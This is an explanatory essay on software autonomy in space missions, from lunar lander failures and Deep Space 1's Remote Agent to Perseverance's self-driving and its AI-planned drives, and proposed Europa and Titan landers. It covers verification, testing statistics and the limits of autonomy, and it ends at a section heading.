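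Three uncrewed landers attempted to land on the Moon in 2025. Firefly Aerospace's Blue Ghost touched down upright in March and worked through 346 hours of lunar daylight, according to Space Daily's *Every private lander that reached the lunar surface before 2025 either crashed* (2026). Intuitive Machines' IM-2 toppled four days after Blue Ghost's landing and operated for less than a day. The company blamed noisy laser altimeters, long polar shadows, and craters that looked different from the pictures its navigation relied on. In June, Japan's ispace lost its Resilience lander because the laser rangefinder supplied valid heights too late for the lander to slow down.

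The landings planned for 2026 added nothing to this record. *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (Foust, 2026) reports that none of the four American robotic landers scheduled for the year had launched by late October. China called off the launch of Chang'e-7 hours before liftoff in August and postponed the mission to at least 2027. Foust counts only Blue Ghost as a full success among the four missions flown so far in NASA's programme for buying commercial lunar deliveries. There have been too few landings to show which design is best, but the failed landers IM-2, Resilience and Schiaparelli all had trouble determining their altitude.

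### A plausibility check or a broader intelligence

A simple check could have caught Schiaparelli's error. The inquiry recommended testing whether the calculated height is negative, or whether it has dropped from 3.7 kilometres to below ground within a second. Engineers can write such a test without foreseeing that a sensor will saturate, because a working lander is never underground.

The software would also have needed a better response when the check failed, so the inquiry recommended back-up landing modes. One such mode could assume that a capsule under a parachute hangs straight down. Schiaparelli was swinging by less than 3 degrees, so this assumption would have caused a height error of about 5 metres in 3.7 kilometres. The radar could then have helped the software correct its estimate of the capsule's orientation before the engines fired.

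A badly chosen check can destroy a lander. In April 2023, ispace's first lander flew over the rim of a lunar crater, and its measured height suddenly rose by about 3 kilometres. The software was designed to reject radar readings that differed too much from its own estimate, so it rejected the correct readings. It calculated that the lander had reached the ground when it was still about 5 kilometres up, and the lander kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out. The radar was also right in Schiaparelli's case. A disagreement between two measurements does not show which one is wrong, so designers need a third source of evidence or a sound rule for choosing between them.

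A more general intelligence might help in such cases. A system with broad knowledge of physics could have reasoned that Schiaparelli would receive no radar echo from the ground if it were upside down. The system would have had about half a minute to do so, between the first radar readings and the engine cut-off. On Mars Polar Lander it would have had far less time, because the lander would have hit the ground about 2.3 seconds after its engines stopped at 40 metres. The language models that de Curtò and colleagues tested on spacecraft faults answered within 2 seconds, but they ran on servers on Earth.

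Any such system would also need authority to override the landing software, and it could wrongly do so during a landing that would have succeeded. Suppose one landing in ten would fail without it, and the system would rescue half of those. It would save 5 landings in 100, so it would do more harm than good if it ruined more than 5 of the other 90, or about one in eighteen. Engineers would have to show before flight that it would ruin fewer than that, which is far harder for a system that forms its own plans than for a check for negative height.

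Amini and colleagues make a stronger case for onboard judgement on poorly mapped worlds. Perseverance could rely on detailed pictures from orbit, but a lander on Saturn's moon Enceladus may have to assess slopes and hazards for itself. They propose terrain navigation, hazard avoidance and fault recovery, which would let a lander handle more kinds of ground, though its only task would still be landing.

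## Remote Agent and the verification of flight software that nobody can watch

In May 1999, NASA tested Remote Agent, a program that worked out its own steps instead of following steps written in advance by engineers, as Mars landers do. Operators sent it goals rather than timed commands. According to MIT Technology Review, it controlled parts of Deep Space 1, a probe for trying out new technology, for 35 hours in one week.

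*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists only two goals: spend an hour a day measuring the craft's position, and thrust with the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Three linked programs turned these goals into action.

The *planner* produced a schedule by starting with an incomplete plan and adding whatever the engineers' model of the spacecraft required. Deep Space 1 had to photograph asteroids to measure its position, so the planner got a list of suitable ones from the navigation software and added turns to point the camera at each. When two activities conflicted, it went back and tried another arrangement. A plan contained 15 to 25 activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to compute.

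The *executive* carried out the schedule. It broke each activity into commands, sent them one by one, and checked that the spacecraft reached the intended state and stayed in it. If a device that should have been on switched off, the executive turned it back on.

The diagnosis program, *Livingstone*, compared the executive's commands with the sensor readings and searched for a combination of component states that could explain both. For example, if the executive commands a fuel valve to open but the pressure behind it does not rise, either the valve or the pressure sensor may have failed. If the engine is producing thrust, the valve must be open, so the sensor is at fault. Livingstone then used the same model to look for a repair. If no repair would let the craft continue its schedule, it waited in a safe configuration while the planner made a new schedule.

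During the test, Rayman (1999) reported in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that Deep Space 1 was 122 million kilometres from Earth and that a radio signal took over 13.5 minutes to make the round trip. Little happens that quickly on a long cruise, so people could have supervised the craft as usual, at a cost. The experiment tested whether software could take over some of their work.

### A deadlock in flight

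Engineers had planned a 12-hour trial before the main test. A fault on the spacecraft on May 6 and a coming asteroid flyby left only one week for testing, so they skipped the trial and started a two-day run on May 17. That day they fed Remote Agent false readings to imitate a camera switch stuck in the "on" position. Its executive tried several times to turn the camera off. Its planner then made a second schedule that allowed for the extra power the camera was using, and the spacecraft took its pictures and started its ion engine.

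Around seven on Tuesday morning, the team realised that Remote Agent had not stopped the engine on time. The executive had stopped sending commands, although the spacecraft and the rest of the software were healthy. Engineers first sent commands that read out the program's state without changing it, then ended the run late that afternoon. A back-up command, which Remote Agent had issued when it started the engine, shut the engine off.

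They found the cause the same day. Two of the executive's *threads*, parts of a program that run side by side, were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send, which is called a *deadlock*. This had not happened in thousands of runs on the ground.

The team quickly wrote a correction, but the project's managers decided not to send it because nobody had time to test it properly. They judged that the deadlock was unlikely to recur within six hours. Engineers spent about ten hours overnight designing and testing a six-hour run to cover the remaining 30 percent of the objectives. On Friday, May 21, that run met them all despite another fault. A reading from the engine got lost on its way to Remote Agent, which made Livingstone's estimate of the engine's state wrong. The error happened to be harmless, and the team never found out why the reading disappeared.

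Ron Garret, who led the executive's development, gave his account of the cause in an interview with Bell, in *LISP in Space*. The executive had its own programming language, and Garret's team had a formal proof that programs written in it could not deadlock. One programmer, unable to make the language do what was needed, called a lower-level command outside it. The proof was sound, but it assumed that programs stayed within the language, so it no longer applied. Garret's memory is not reliable on every point, since he recalls that engineers freed the stuck program and let the run continue, whereas the records from 1999 show that they stopped it.

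### Checking every order of events

A test runs a program's threads in one order, chosen by the computer's scheduler. *Model checking* examines every possible order. An engineer writes a simplified model of the program with a limited number of states, and a tool explores every state the model can reach.

A small example shows how this works. Process A needs news from process B. B sends a signal and then waits for A's reply. Each signal adds one to a counter, and A remembers the last value it saw. If the counter still has that value, A goes to sleep until the next signal arrives. If the counter has changed, A stores the new value, replies to B and starts again. B's signal can arrive at three different points:

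| Order of events | Result |
|---|---|
| B signals, A checks | The counter has changed, so A replies |
| A checks, A sleeps, B signals | The signal wakes A, and A replies |
| A checks, B signals, A sleeps | A misses the signal and sleeps while B waits for a reply |

The third order leads to a deadlock. A model checker would describe each state by A's next step, B's next step and whether the counter has changed. If B's signal and the start of its wait count as one step, and A's update and reply as another, the system can reach seven states. Six have a possible next step, but in the seventh A is asleep and B is waiting, so neither can continue.

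Programmers can fix this with a *critical section*, which makes A check and go to sleep in a single step that nothing can interrupt. The system can then reach only four states, and each has a next step.

Ordinary tests would probably miss the error. If the gap between A's check and its sleep lasts ten microseconds, and B signals once a second at a random moment, one signal in 100,000 will fall into the gap. In that case, 5,000 test runs of one signal each would have only about a 5 percent chance of exposing the error. The model checker would find it in its first search, because its search doesn't depend on how likely each order of events is.

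NASA researchers had tried this on Remote Agent in April and May 1997, two years before the flight. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* reports that Havelund, Lowry and colleagues applied a model checker called SPIN to the part of the executive that stops tasks from making conflicting demands on the spacecraft. They found five errors. One only wasted time, and the other four arose from unlucky timing. In one of those four, an interruption could end a task just as it was releasing its claim on a device, so the device stayed locked. Another was a missed signal like the one in the example. The executive's developers thought that tests would probably not have found these errors.

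The deadlock in flight had the same form as that missed signal, but it was in a different part of the executive, which programmers wrote after the 1997 check had ended. The researchers were evaluating the tool, and they had neither the assignment nor the staff to check the whole program. The faulty lines also fit Garret's account, because they read the event counter through a notation that Lisp normally reserves for accessing another module's internals.

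After the failure, Havelund and colleagues tested whether model checking could have found the error. On Friday afternoon, without help from the engineers who had diagnosed it, one group began reading the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group modelled them, and by Sunday morning the checker had reported the deadlock. Members of both groups had recognised the pattern from 1997, so the exercise showed that the tool could quickly confirm a suspicion, but not that it could have searched the whole program unaided.

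Most of the work in 1997 went into writing the model. Researchers spent about 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to 500 by hand, while each search took at most 20 seconds. They did not prove that the reduction preserved every error, so finding no errors would have been weaker evidence than the errors they found.

### What tests can show

Engineers tested Remote Agent on a series of computers, from office workstations to copies of the flight hardware. The cheaper machines simulated the spacecraft crudely and could skip waiting time, so a six-day run took less than an hour. The most faithful ones ran in real time, and on one of them the team completed only ten tests in four weeks. The team therefore tested a wide range of faults on the cheaper machines and used the most faithful ones mainly to test the expected course of events.

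A fault could have required a new schedule at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two-day run. The engineers identified 25 moments at which the schedule's structure would change and ran 88 tests at or between them. The tests exposed two new errors and showed that the planner would fail to find a schedule in time for about 0.5 percent of starting moments, so the team prepared a procedure for that case.

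An earlier set of automatic tests had missed such problems. The tests assumed the craft would never need more than 20 minutes to turn, although some turns took over an hour. They also varied only two conditions together, but one of the failures depended on three.

During the flight, the team also ran a *ground twin*, a copy of the planner on Earth that received the same data. On the first morning, the planner in space tried many more arrangements than the ground test had predicted. This alarmed the team until they found that the two planners had different lists of asteroids and that the onboard schedule was correct for its list. A twin can reveal a difference quickly, but people still have to work out which copy is right.

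A simple formula shows how much confidence tests can give. If a system fails in a fraction p of trials, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials, that chance must be at most 5 percent when p is 1/1,000:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

This takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4,700. At ten tests every four weeks, 3,000 tests would take 23 years.

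Even that number is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in flight. Running one scenario 3,000 times on the same computer shows little about a different scenario, or about small differences in timing. Strictly, any change to the software also restarts the count. The Remote Agent team faced this problem as the launch of the experiment approached, and a board reviewed every proposed correction. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including 8 of the last 20. The team often preferred to keep a known error and avoid the situation that triggered it.

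### Monitors and repairs

A *runtime monitor* is a simple, well-checked program that overrides a complex one if the complex one leaves set limits. Deep Space 1's ordinary fault protection did this for Remote Agent. Engineers gave Remote Agent slightly tighter thresholds so that it would respond to a fault first. If Remote Agent did not solve the problem quickly, fault protection would switch it off and take over. A single command from Earth could also disable Remote Agent.

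Monitors can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a complex program makes a dangerous error in one mission in 1,000, and its monitor misses one such error in 1,000. The two together fail once in a million missions. Engineers could support each figure with 3,000 trials, whereas testing the combination directly would take 3 million. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the monitor and the program fail independently, which is unlikely if both rely on the same faulty sensor. A monitor also helps only if there is something safe to switch to, which a spacecraft landing on Mars does not have.

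Fault protection did not respond to the deadlock because nothing on the spacecraft was outside its limits. A time limit can catch such failures. The back-up command that shut off the ion engine worked this way, since Remote Agent had issued it before the engine could become a problem. Many computers have a similar protection, a *watchdog timer*, which restarts them if an expected task does not finish in time.

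In 1997, a watchdog kept restarting the Mars Pathfinder lander's computer because a minor task held a shared resource that a more urgent task needed. The restarts protected the lander, but it lost work each time. Engineers reproduced the fault on a copy of the system on Earth and sent a software change to the lander. One of them discusses the episode in *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves* (Woehr, 1999).

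Repairing software in flight is risky because a hurried correction can introduce a new error. It can also be slow. *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, by Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, reports that a major software release for a later satellite with an onboard planner took three weeks to transmit and days to check. The team managed only four in about 18 months. They could change the planner's model of the spacecraft more easily, because it was in a file separate from the program. While waiting for a fix, they avoided known errors by restricting what the satellite did, as the Remote Agent team had done.

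### Earth Observing-1

NASA launched the satellite Earth Observing-1 in 2000 to photograph the ground. Operators could contact it about eight times a day, for ten minutes each. The signal's travel time was negligible, but an eruption or a flood could change during the wait of almost three hours between contacts.

From January 2004 the satellite could respond by itself. When it photographed a volcano such as Etna, software on board searched the image for new lava. If it found any, a planner scheduled another picture, and a third program turned the schedule into commands. If nothing had changed, the satellite could discard the image and move to the next target. According to JPL's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*, the system operated the satellite until 2017, acquired over 67,000 images and issued about 3 million commands. Over 35 percent of the volcano images that alerts triggered showed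 active heat, more than 100 times the rate of routine monitoring.

Engineers limited the damage the software could do. They ran it on the data recorder's processor, separate from the main computer. The planner, the program that issued commands, and the original flight software each checked safety rules, and people on the ground kept control of orbit changes.

These limits mattered more than the number of tests. JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* describes a formal trial of 20 experiments. If all 20 had succeeded, they would have shown with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate was below 14 percent. The satellite then made over 3,000 more autonomous observations by August 2005, while its controllers could still intervene at the next contact.

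The mission's annual operating cost fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million, and JPL attributes about half of the saving to the autonomous software.

### Software that learns from examples

Earth Observing-1 also carried learned software. Scientists first wrote rules for distinguishing snow, water, ice and land in images. The team then trained a *support vector machine*, a program that learns the boundaries between categories from labelled examples, and it outperformed the scientists' rules. The team did not have to prove that the classifier was always right, because a mistake could waste an observation but could not endanger the satellite.

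Learned software is much harder to verify when a mistake could destroy the system, partly because it lacks a complete specification. Engineers can state that a valve must close within a second, but nobody can define in advance every arrangement of pixels that shows ice, so engineers can only supply examples. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on workshops with researchers, industry and government, calls the lack of clear requirements a significant bottleneck for verification.

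The number of possible states is also too large. Thirty on-off switches have over a billion combinations. The number of possible 100-by-100-pixel grayscale images with 256 shades has over 24,000 digits. A model checker can handle such a system only if engineers can simplify it without losing the important errors, and there are few obvious ways to do that for a trained network.

Unfamiliar inputs are also a problem, because an ordinary classifier assigns every image to one of its categories, even images unlike any in its training. Hand-written rules can fail in the same way. Clouds or heavy smoke could cause Earth Observing-1's flood detector to fail, but engineers can read such a rule and see why it failed.

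Broad planning software has some of these problems even if it does not learn. People could read Remote Agent's models, but its developers had no method for predicting its behaviour in new situations, so they could not state exactly where it would act correctly. Its reasoning programs were general enough for other missions, but its models limited it to one spacecraft and a short list of activities, a limit that a general-purpose agent would not have.

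Several teams flew learned controllers in 2025. Researchers at Stanford University used one on Astrobee, a robot that flies inside the International Space Station. A neural network generated a starting path, and a conventional program refined it and enforced the safety constraints. The starting paths reduced the conventional program's steps by about 60 percent for turning movements, and by about half when the obstacles resembled those in training. Because the network never controlled the robot directly, a poor starting path would mainly have made the program take longer. NASA engineers similarly used a simulator to check AI-written drive plans for the Perseverance rover before sending them.

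Other teams let the network issue the control commands. In May 2025 the US Naval Research Laboratory flew Astrobee with a controller that had learned by trial and error in simulation. In October a team at the University of Würzburg used the same kind of training to turn a small satellite, InnoCube, to a chosen orientation. These flights showed that behaviour learned in simulation can work in orbit, but not how often it would fail. One successful manoeuvre on its own shows only that the failure rate is below 95 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

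### Why Remote Agent had few successors

The developers expected their software to be used much more than it was. In JPL's *Futuristic Software Demonstrated on Deep Space 1 Wins NASA Award*, one of the project's managers predicted that Remote Agent would make new classes of missions possible. Earth Observing-1 began running Livingstone 2, an improved version of Remote Agent's diagnosis program, in late 2004. But NASA did not give a similar system control of a routine deep-space mission.

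Amini and colleagues mainly blame institutional caution for the limited use of autonomy. Teams compete for missions, so they propose designs that have flown before, and reviewers regard autonomy as a risk even when it might reduce risk. Different parts of NASA also fund their own projects without a common plan. As evidence, they cite successful functions that few later missions adopted. One chose targets for an instrument on the Curiosity rover and hit the preferred kind of rock 93 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for blind aiming. Many of them develop autonomy at NASA and would benefit from more funding for it, but a NASA study group led by Carl Sagan made a similar complaint in 1980.

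*The Remote Agent Experiment* (Garret, 2012) calls the project a technological success but a political disaster that stopped NASA from flying autonomous missions. Earth Observing-1 contradicts the claim that such missions stopped, at least for satellites near Earth. Garret's interview with Bell also points to poor management. Four teams from three institutions built the software, and nobody was in charge of the whole project. Delays reduced Remote Agent's role from running the entire mission to a short experiment.

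There were also good technical reasons for doubt. The planner took about an hour to produce a schedule, too long for an emergency. It accounted for 233 of the project's 580 problem reports, and many of its failures appeared only in the last four months. Only one or two people could write its goals correctly. NASA's usual scale for judging a technology's readiness also suits hardware better than autonomy. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) explains that engineers cannot fully reproduce space on Earth, and that mistakes during tests in orbit are expensive.

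Managers also had an economic reason to refuse, because people could already supervise a cruising spacecraft at an acceptable cost. Garret valued Deep Space 1 at $150 million. If autonomy saved $1 million a year, about as much as on Earth Observing-1, the expected loss would exceed the saving once the software added more than a 1-in-150 chance per year of losing the craft. To rule out a risk that high from flight experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, NASA would need about 450 spacecraft-years without a loss.

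Earth Observing-1's engineers avoided this requirement by limiting the software's authority. On missions without such limits, a manager with no prejudice against new software could still reasonably refuse to give it control of the whole spacecraft. Institutional caution better explains the slow spread of functions such as Curiosity's target selection, where a mistake wastes little more than a measurement.

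## Perseverance: rover drives planned on Earth and carried out alone

A rover on Mars can stop and wait for instructions, unlike a lander during descent. Maimone, Verma and colleagues report in *Roving on the Edge* (2026) that a wildfire closed JPL in January 2025 and the team suspended work with Perseverance for twelve days. The mission lost time, but the rover still worked when the team returned. Humans can therefore supervise a rover, though waiting for their instructions slows the mission.

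Nobody can steer Perseverance from Earth while it moves. In December 2025 Mars was 362 million kilometres away, and a signal took 20 minutes to arrive. The rover's top speed is 4.2 centimetres per second, so it could cover 100 metres between sending a picture of a hazard and receiving an order to stop.

People could instead approve one short movement at a time, like the operators in Ferrell's "move and wait" experiments. On December 10, 2025, Perseverance drove 246 metres in two and a half hours. Waiting 40 minutes between ten-metre steps would have added 16 hours to the drive, even with an unbroken link to Earth. The team therefore approves a whole drive at once.

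Perseverance spends much of its time waiting. *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024) cites a study of three campaigns by the Curiosity rover, in which 48 percent of Martian days, or *sols*, contributed little to the mission's objectives. In Perseverance's first three campaigns, nearly 50 percent of sols did not advance the campaign.

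### A planning day

Engineers begin the day by using images and measurements from the last drive to check where the rover stopped and how it performed. Planners then draw the next route in a graphical program called MobSketch. According to *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023), the program converts the drawing into commands and updates them whenever a planner changes the drawing. On earlier missions, people had to write and maintain those commands themselves. Other programs check the commands and estimate how long the drive will take.

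The route is a series of *waypoints*, fixed locations where the rover starts following new instructions, usually no more than 100 metres apart. The team sends the plan through the Deep Space Network, and the rover carries it out. Planners see only part of the results, and only after the drive. The rover takes about one pair of images per metre, or more than 250 megabytes on a 200-metre drive. Engineers normally retrieve every fifth pair, the last five pairs and, after some faults, the pairs taken just before the rover stopped.

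A Martian day, or sol, lasts about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth, so working hours on the two planets drift apart. If the team finishes its commands near the end of a sol, the rover cannot act on them until the next one, as *Overcoming the Challenges of Solar Rover Autonomy* (2018) explains.

Until October 2023 people also fixed the time of every activity in advance. They could not predict how long activities would take, so they allowed generous margins, and the rover often finished early and sat idle. Since October 5, 2023, software called On Board Planner has adjusted the schedule aboard the rover, as Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) describe in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*. It makes a new schedule when the rover wakes, when an activity fails, or when one ends earlier or later than expected, according to a JPL presentation (2025). Unlike Remote Agent's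 planner, it never goes back to move an activity it has already placed, which saves computation. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reported that the software raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10 percent.

### Steering around rocks

Between waypoints, Perseverance can steer itself with software called AutoNav. The software examines the ground up to 15 metres ahead, chooses a path without obstacles and directs the wheels along it, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*. In 2023 the rover used AutoNav to cross a boulder field half a kilometre wide in about a third of the time other NASA rovers would have needed. People had planned only the general route, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*.

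Maimone and colleagues put the share of autonomous driving at over 90 percent, but in their breakdown of Perseverance's first 42 kilometres, the rover used AutoNav, the mode that steers around obstacles, for only 75 percent of the distance. It covered another 23 percent in a mode that follows the path from Earth and ignores the onboard terrain analysis.

AutoNav also allows longer gaps between human decisions. In spring 2022 the team cut back scientific work to reach an ancient river delta quickly, and the rover drove 5 kilometres in 31 sols. Over the last three sols it covered 699.9 metres without people sending it a new path.

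Longer drives are limited partly because the rover's estimate of its position becomes less certain as it moves. On February 2, 2026, after a 159-metre drive, Perseverance corrected the estimate itself by matching its own pictures to a map made from orbit. The calculation ran on a fast commercial processor whose memory has at least 46 unreliable cells, so the software repeats it and accepts an answer only if two runs agree to within about 10 centimetres. The first run that day failed a memory check, and the next two agreed. Like a persistence check, repeating the calculation catches random errors but not errors that recur in every run.

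### Choosing rocks

After a drive, a rover can have hours of daylight and power available before anyone on Earth has seen its new surroundings. The AEGIS program uses that time to select rocks for a laser instrument to analyse. It has run routinely on Curiosity since 2016 and first ran on Perseverance in 2022.

According to JPL, AEGIS takes a picture with the navigation cameras, finds the outlines of rocks, and measures features such as their size, shape and brightness. It discards unsafe or unsuitable targets, ranks the rest against a profile set by scientists, and points the instrument at the best one. This takes 2.5 to 7.5 minutes. Before aiming, it also checks that the instrument will not point at the Sun or hit the rover as it moves. By May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets for Curiosity and 293 for Perseverance, and none of its actions on Perseverance had triggered the rover's safety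 protections.

Before AEGIS, Curiosity sometimes fired its laser at a preset angle without knowing what was there, and about half the time it hit soil, according to JPL's *Laser-Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science*. *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) reports that over 2.5 kilometres of driving into new terrain, AEGIS chose the most desired kind of material more than 93 percent of the time. The researchers expected blind aiming to hit that material 24 percent of the time on the same ground. Over its first four years on Curiosity, AEGIS chose the most desired material more than 86 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent expected from blind aiming.

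Scientists set the profile of the rocks AEGIS looks for, and they decide what to do with the results. At one site, AEGIS's measurements showed that the rocks lacked the chemistry the team wanted, so the team drove on without using up a sampling attempt.

### What stays with people

AutoNav measures the shape of the ground but not what it is made of, so a patch of loose sand can look like a safe, flat path. Planners must mark such places in advance as *keep-out zones*, along with scientific targets and any sample tubes on the ground. They also choose the overall route. In 2022 they chose a 4.8-kilometre route to the delta around a field of sand ripples instead of a shorter one through it, because the longer route would take fewer sols of driving and carry less risk of faults.

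The rover also cannot change its own safety limits. Engineers had set AutoNav to avoid slopes steeper than 16 degrees, based on tests of a similar rover in pure sand. This limit worked for three years on the crater floor, but for two months in spring 2024 the ground was so steep or rocky that the rover could not use AutoNav. Engineers ran simulations, raised the limit and revised the software. When they began using the new version in August 2025, they kept some features off because they had not finished testing them, having removed motors from the test rover on Earth for another experiment.

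Later in 2024 the rover reached ground that caused a different problem for its software. Perseverance measures its movement by tracking features from one image to the next, and a 75-metre stretch had so few features that tracking repeatedly failed. Two drives stopped with faults. For the third, planners switched off the usual protection and instead required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They knew that the ground was firm and that the rover could free itself after 20 metres of spinning its wheels. After 26 metres the rover reached ground with enough features, and tracking recovered.

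Human planners also make mistakes. That autumn, they judged a slope of 15 to 20 degrees easy to climb because it resembled ground that earlier drives had crossed. The slope was so loose that many drives stopped with faults, and the team had to find a rockier way up. The error delayed the rover by some sols but did no reported damage, because the rover stopped when it slipped too much and waited for a new plan.

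### The Self-Reliant Rover

Faults like these usually have harmless causes, according to JPL, but rovers currently wait until people on Earth have assessed them. JPL's Self-Reliant Rover project tested how much time a rover could save by doing more of this work itself. Scientists gave it goals, such as surveying examples of a type of rock, and each goal had a value. Planning software on the rover searched for the schedule with the highest total value within its power and time limits. Other software identified slippery ground, chose follow-up observations and determined whether a drive could resume after a fault.

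Russino, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *Pathogen*, reported that the rover surveyed an area in 6 sols instead of 28 (80 percent fewer) and visited 11 locations in a week instead of 3 (267 percent more). Amini and colleagues cite both percentages to argue for moving more functions on board.

These figures are much weaker evidence than AutoNav's record on Mars because of the test conditions. The test took place in 2018 in JPL's Mars Yard, an outdoor area on Earth, which the researchers treated as eight times its real size. Three scientists from the Curiosity mission set the goals. No rover of Curiosity's type drove the course for comparison, so the researchers estimated its performance by assuming that it could survey at most one location each time people on Earth sent new instructions and would need extra rounds to get past sand. The result depends heavily on those assumptions. The software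 also had bugs, so the team restarted it from saved points when something went wrong and combined the successful runs.

The scientists would sometimes have chosen different observations, but they judged that the rover had surveyed every location well enough. The planner could not recognise an unreachable goal, such as a target in the middle of a sand trap, and might have kept trying to reach it.

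JPL has ended the project, but Perseverance has since gained more limited versions of two of the project's functions, onboard scheduling and matching pictures to an orbital map.

### Waypoints written by Claude

On December 8 and 10, 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that a general-purpose AI model had planned. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes them as the first such drives on another world. JPL used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, which can interpret images as well as text.

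The model used high-resolution images from a camera orbiting Mars and data on the slope of the terrain to identify bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and to produce a continuous path with waypoints. Engineers then ran the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 *telemetry variables*, the readings the rover would send back about itself, before sending the commands to Mars.

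Several details come only from Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of rover driving. It worked in Claude Code, a tool that lets it write and run programs. It wrote its commands in Rover Markup Language, a format made for an earlier pair of rovers. It built the path from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own waypoints.

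JPL and Anthropic differ on how much people contributed. JPL says the AI created the route without input from human route planners. Anthropic says JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. The drivers adjusted the route at one narrow corridor because pictures from the rover's cameras, which the model had not received, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent a correction to its own product, so its version is probably accurate. The accounts are compatible if JPL meant that planners did not help to draft the route.

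The correction was small, but it concerned sand, which AutoNav cannot recognise as a hazard. The simulation might not have caught the problem either, because a virtual rover encounters only the terrain in its model. The 500,000 variables reflect how closely engineers examined each simulated drive, not how many different situations they tried.

On Mars, AutoNav steered between the model's waypoints as it does between waypoints set by people. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the alternative paths that the software considered at each moment on December 10. Planners use such reconstructions to understand why AutoNav chose one path over another.

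Both drives succeeded, but two successes show only that the failure rate is below about 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Neither JPL nor Anthropic compared the routes with ones that people had drawn for the same ground. Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate the method will halve route-planning time. The time saved will depend on how carefully planners keep checking the results.

NASA does not appear to have announced another AI-planned drive since. *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars* (Brown, 2026), published in August, mentions only the 2025 test. By October 14, 2026, the rover had driven 45.22 kilometres, a record for any vehicle on another world (Gough, 2026, *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*). The two AI-planned drives make up about 1 percent of that distance.

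In the test, a general-purpose model on Earth proposed a route, and narrow software on Mars carried it out. Engineers could examine the whole proposal before the rover moved, because it was a finished list of commands in a format that their existing tools could check. The signal delay did not shorten that review, since the rover could stay parked until they had finished. The drives are therefore evidence that a general-purpose model can reduce the effort of human supervision, but they did not test whether such a model could operate without it.

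## Outer-planet and interstellar missions: the case for general intelligence on board

Perseverance could stay parked while engineers checked its route because its nuclear generator will run for years. A lander on Jupiter's moon Europa would run on a battery, so every hour spent waiting for Earth would use up part of its battery life. A craft farther from the Sun waits several hours for a reply, and one at another star would wait years. Designers also know less about these places than they knew about Mars when they sent the first rovers. The case for carrying a broadly capable system on board is strongest for these missions, because help comes slowly and nobody can list beforehand what the craft will find.

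### Europa and Titan

The Europa lander is still a concept. Topcu and colleagues expect that it would last about 20 days on the surface. Touma, Daş and colleagues (2025) add in *AI Space Cortex* that it might have no relay satellite, in which case it could contact Earth for only about 40 of the 85 hours that Europa takes to circle Jupiter. A signal's round trip would take more than an hour, but the gaps in contact would last about 45 hours. If the lander went into safe mode at the start of a gap, it would lose over 9 percent of its 480 hours before anyone on Earth could respond.

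Humans could therefore supervise most of the lander's work, but waiting for instructions would use up some of its limited operating time. A relay satellite could shorten the communication gaps, but the mission would then need a second spacecraft. A larger battery would help less, because radiation around Jupiter would eventually destroy the electronics anyway.

Touma and colleagues would let the lander decide where to dig, whether signs of life justify another sample from the same spot, how to recover from a fault, and when to stop work and use its remaining energy to send data. People make most of these choices for Perseverance. Some are easy to automate. For example, the lander can stop digging when its remaining energy falls to what the transmission needs, plus a margin. An earlier prototype, tested on a glacier in Alaska, chose tasks by comparing their expected scientific value and needed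 little human intervention.

Choosing where to dig is harder, because the best pictures of Europa so far show nothing smaller than several metres. Touma and colleagues use general AI models for this step. Software divides a picture of the ground into patches, and a language model that can interpret images ranks the patches as scientific targets. A conventional program with a fixed set of states then moves the arm, and another program checks for faulty parts. The team tested the system on a lander with a robotic arm at JPL and introduced faults for it to diagnose. The language model gives the lander broader judgement about the ground, but the lander can still only dig, analyse, repair itself and transmit.

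NASA's Dragonfly, a nuclear-powered rotorcraft, is due to reach Saturn's moon Titan in the 2030s. It will have no relay satellite, and Earth always appears close to the Sun in Titan's sky, so Dragonfly will lose contact during each Titan night, which lasts about eight Earth days. By day, a message and its reply can take 2.6 hours. A flight will take well under an hour, so nobody on Earth could correct it before it ended. In the air, Dragonfly will have to keep itself stable, track its position without satellite navigation, and find level ground for landing.

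Dragonfly can wait on the ground for weeks, because its generator keeps it warm and recharges the battery it flies on. Its designers have therefore planned flights in which it surveys a new site and returns to a known landing site, so that people can study the pictures before it moves. People cannot supervise it live during a flight, but flying is a narrow task. Broader questions, such as which dune or crater to visit, come up on the ground, where Dragonfly can wait for an answer.

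### One craft in place of many missions

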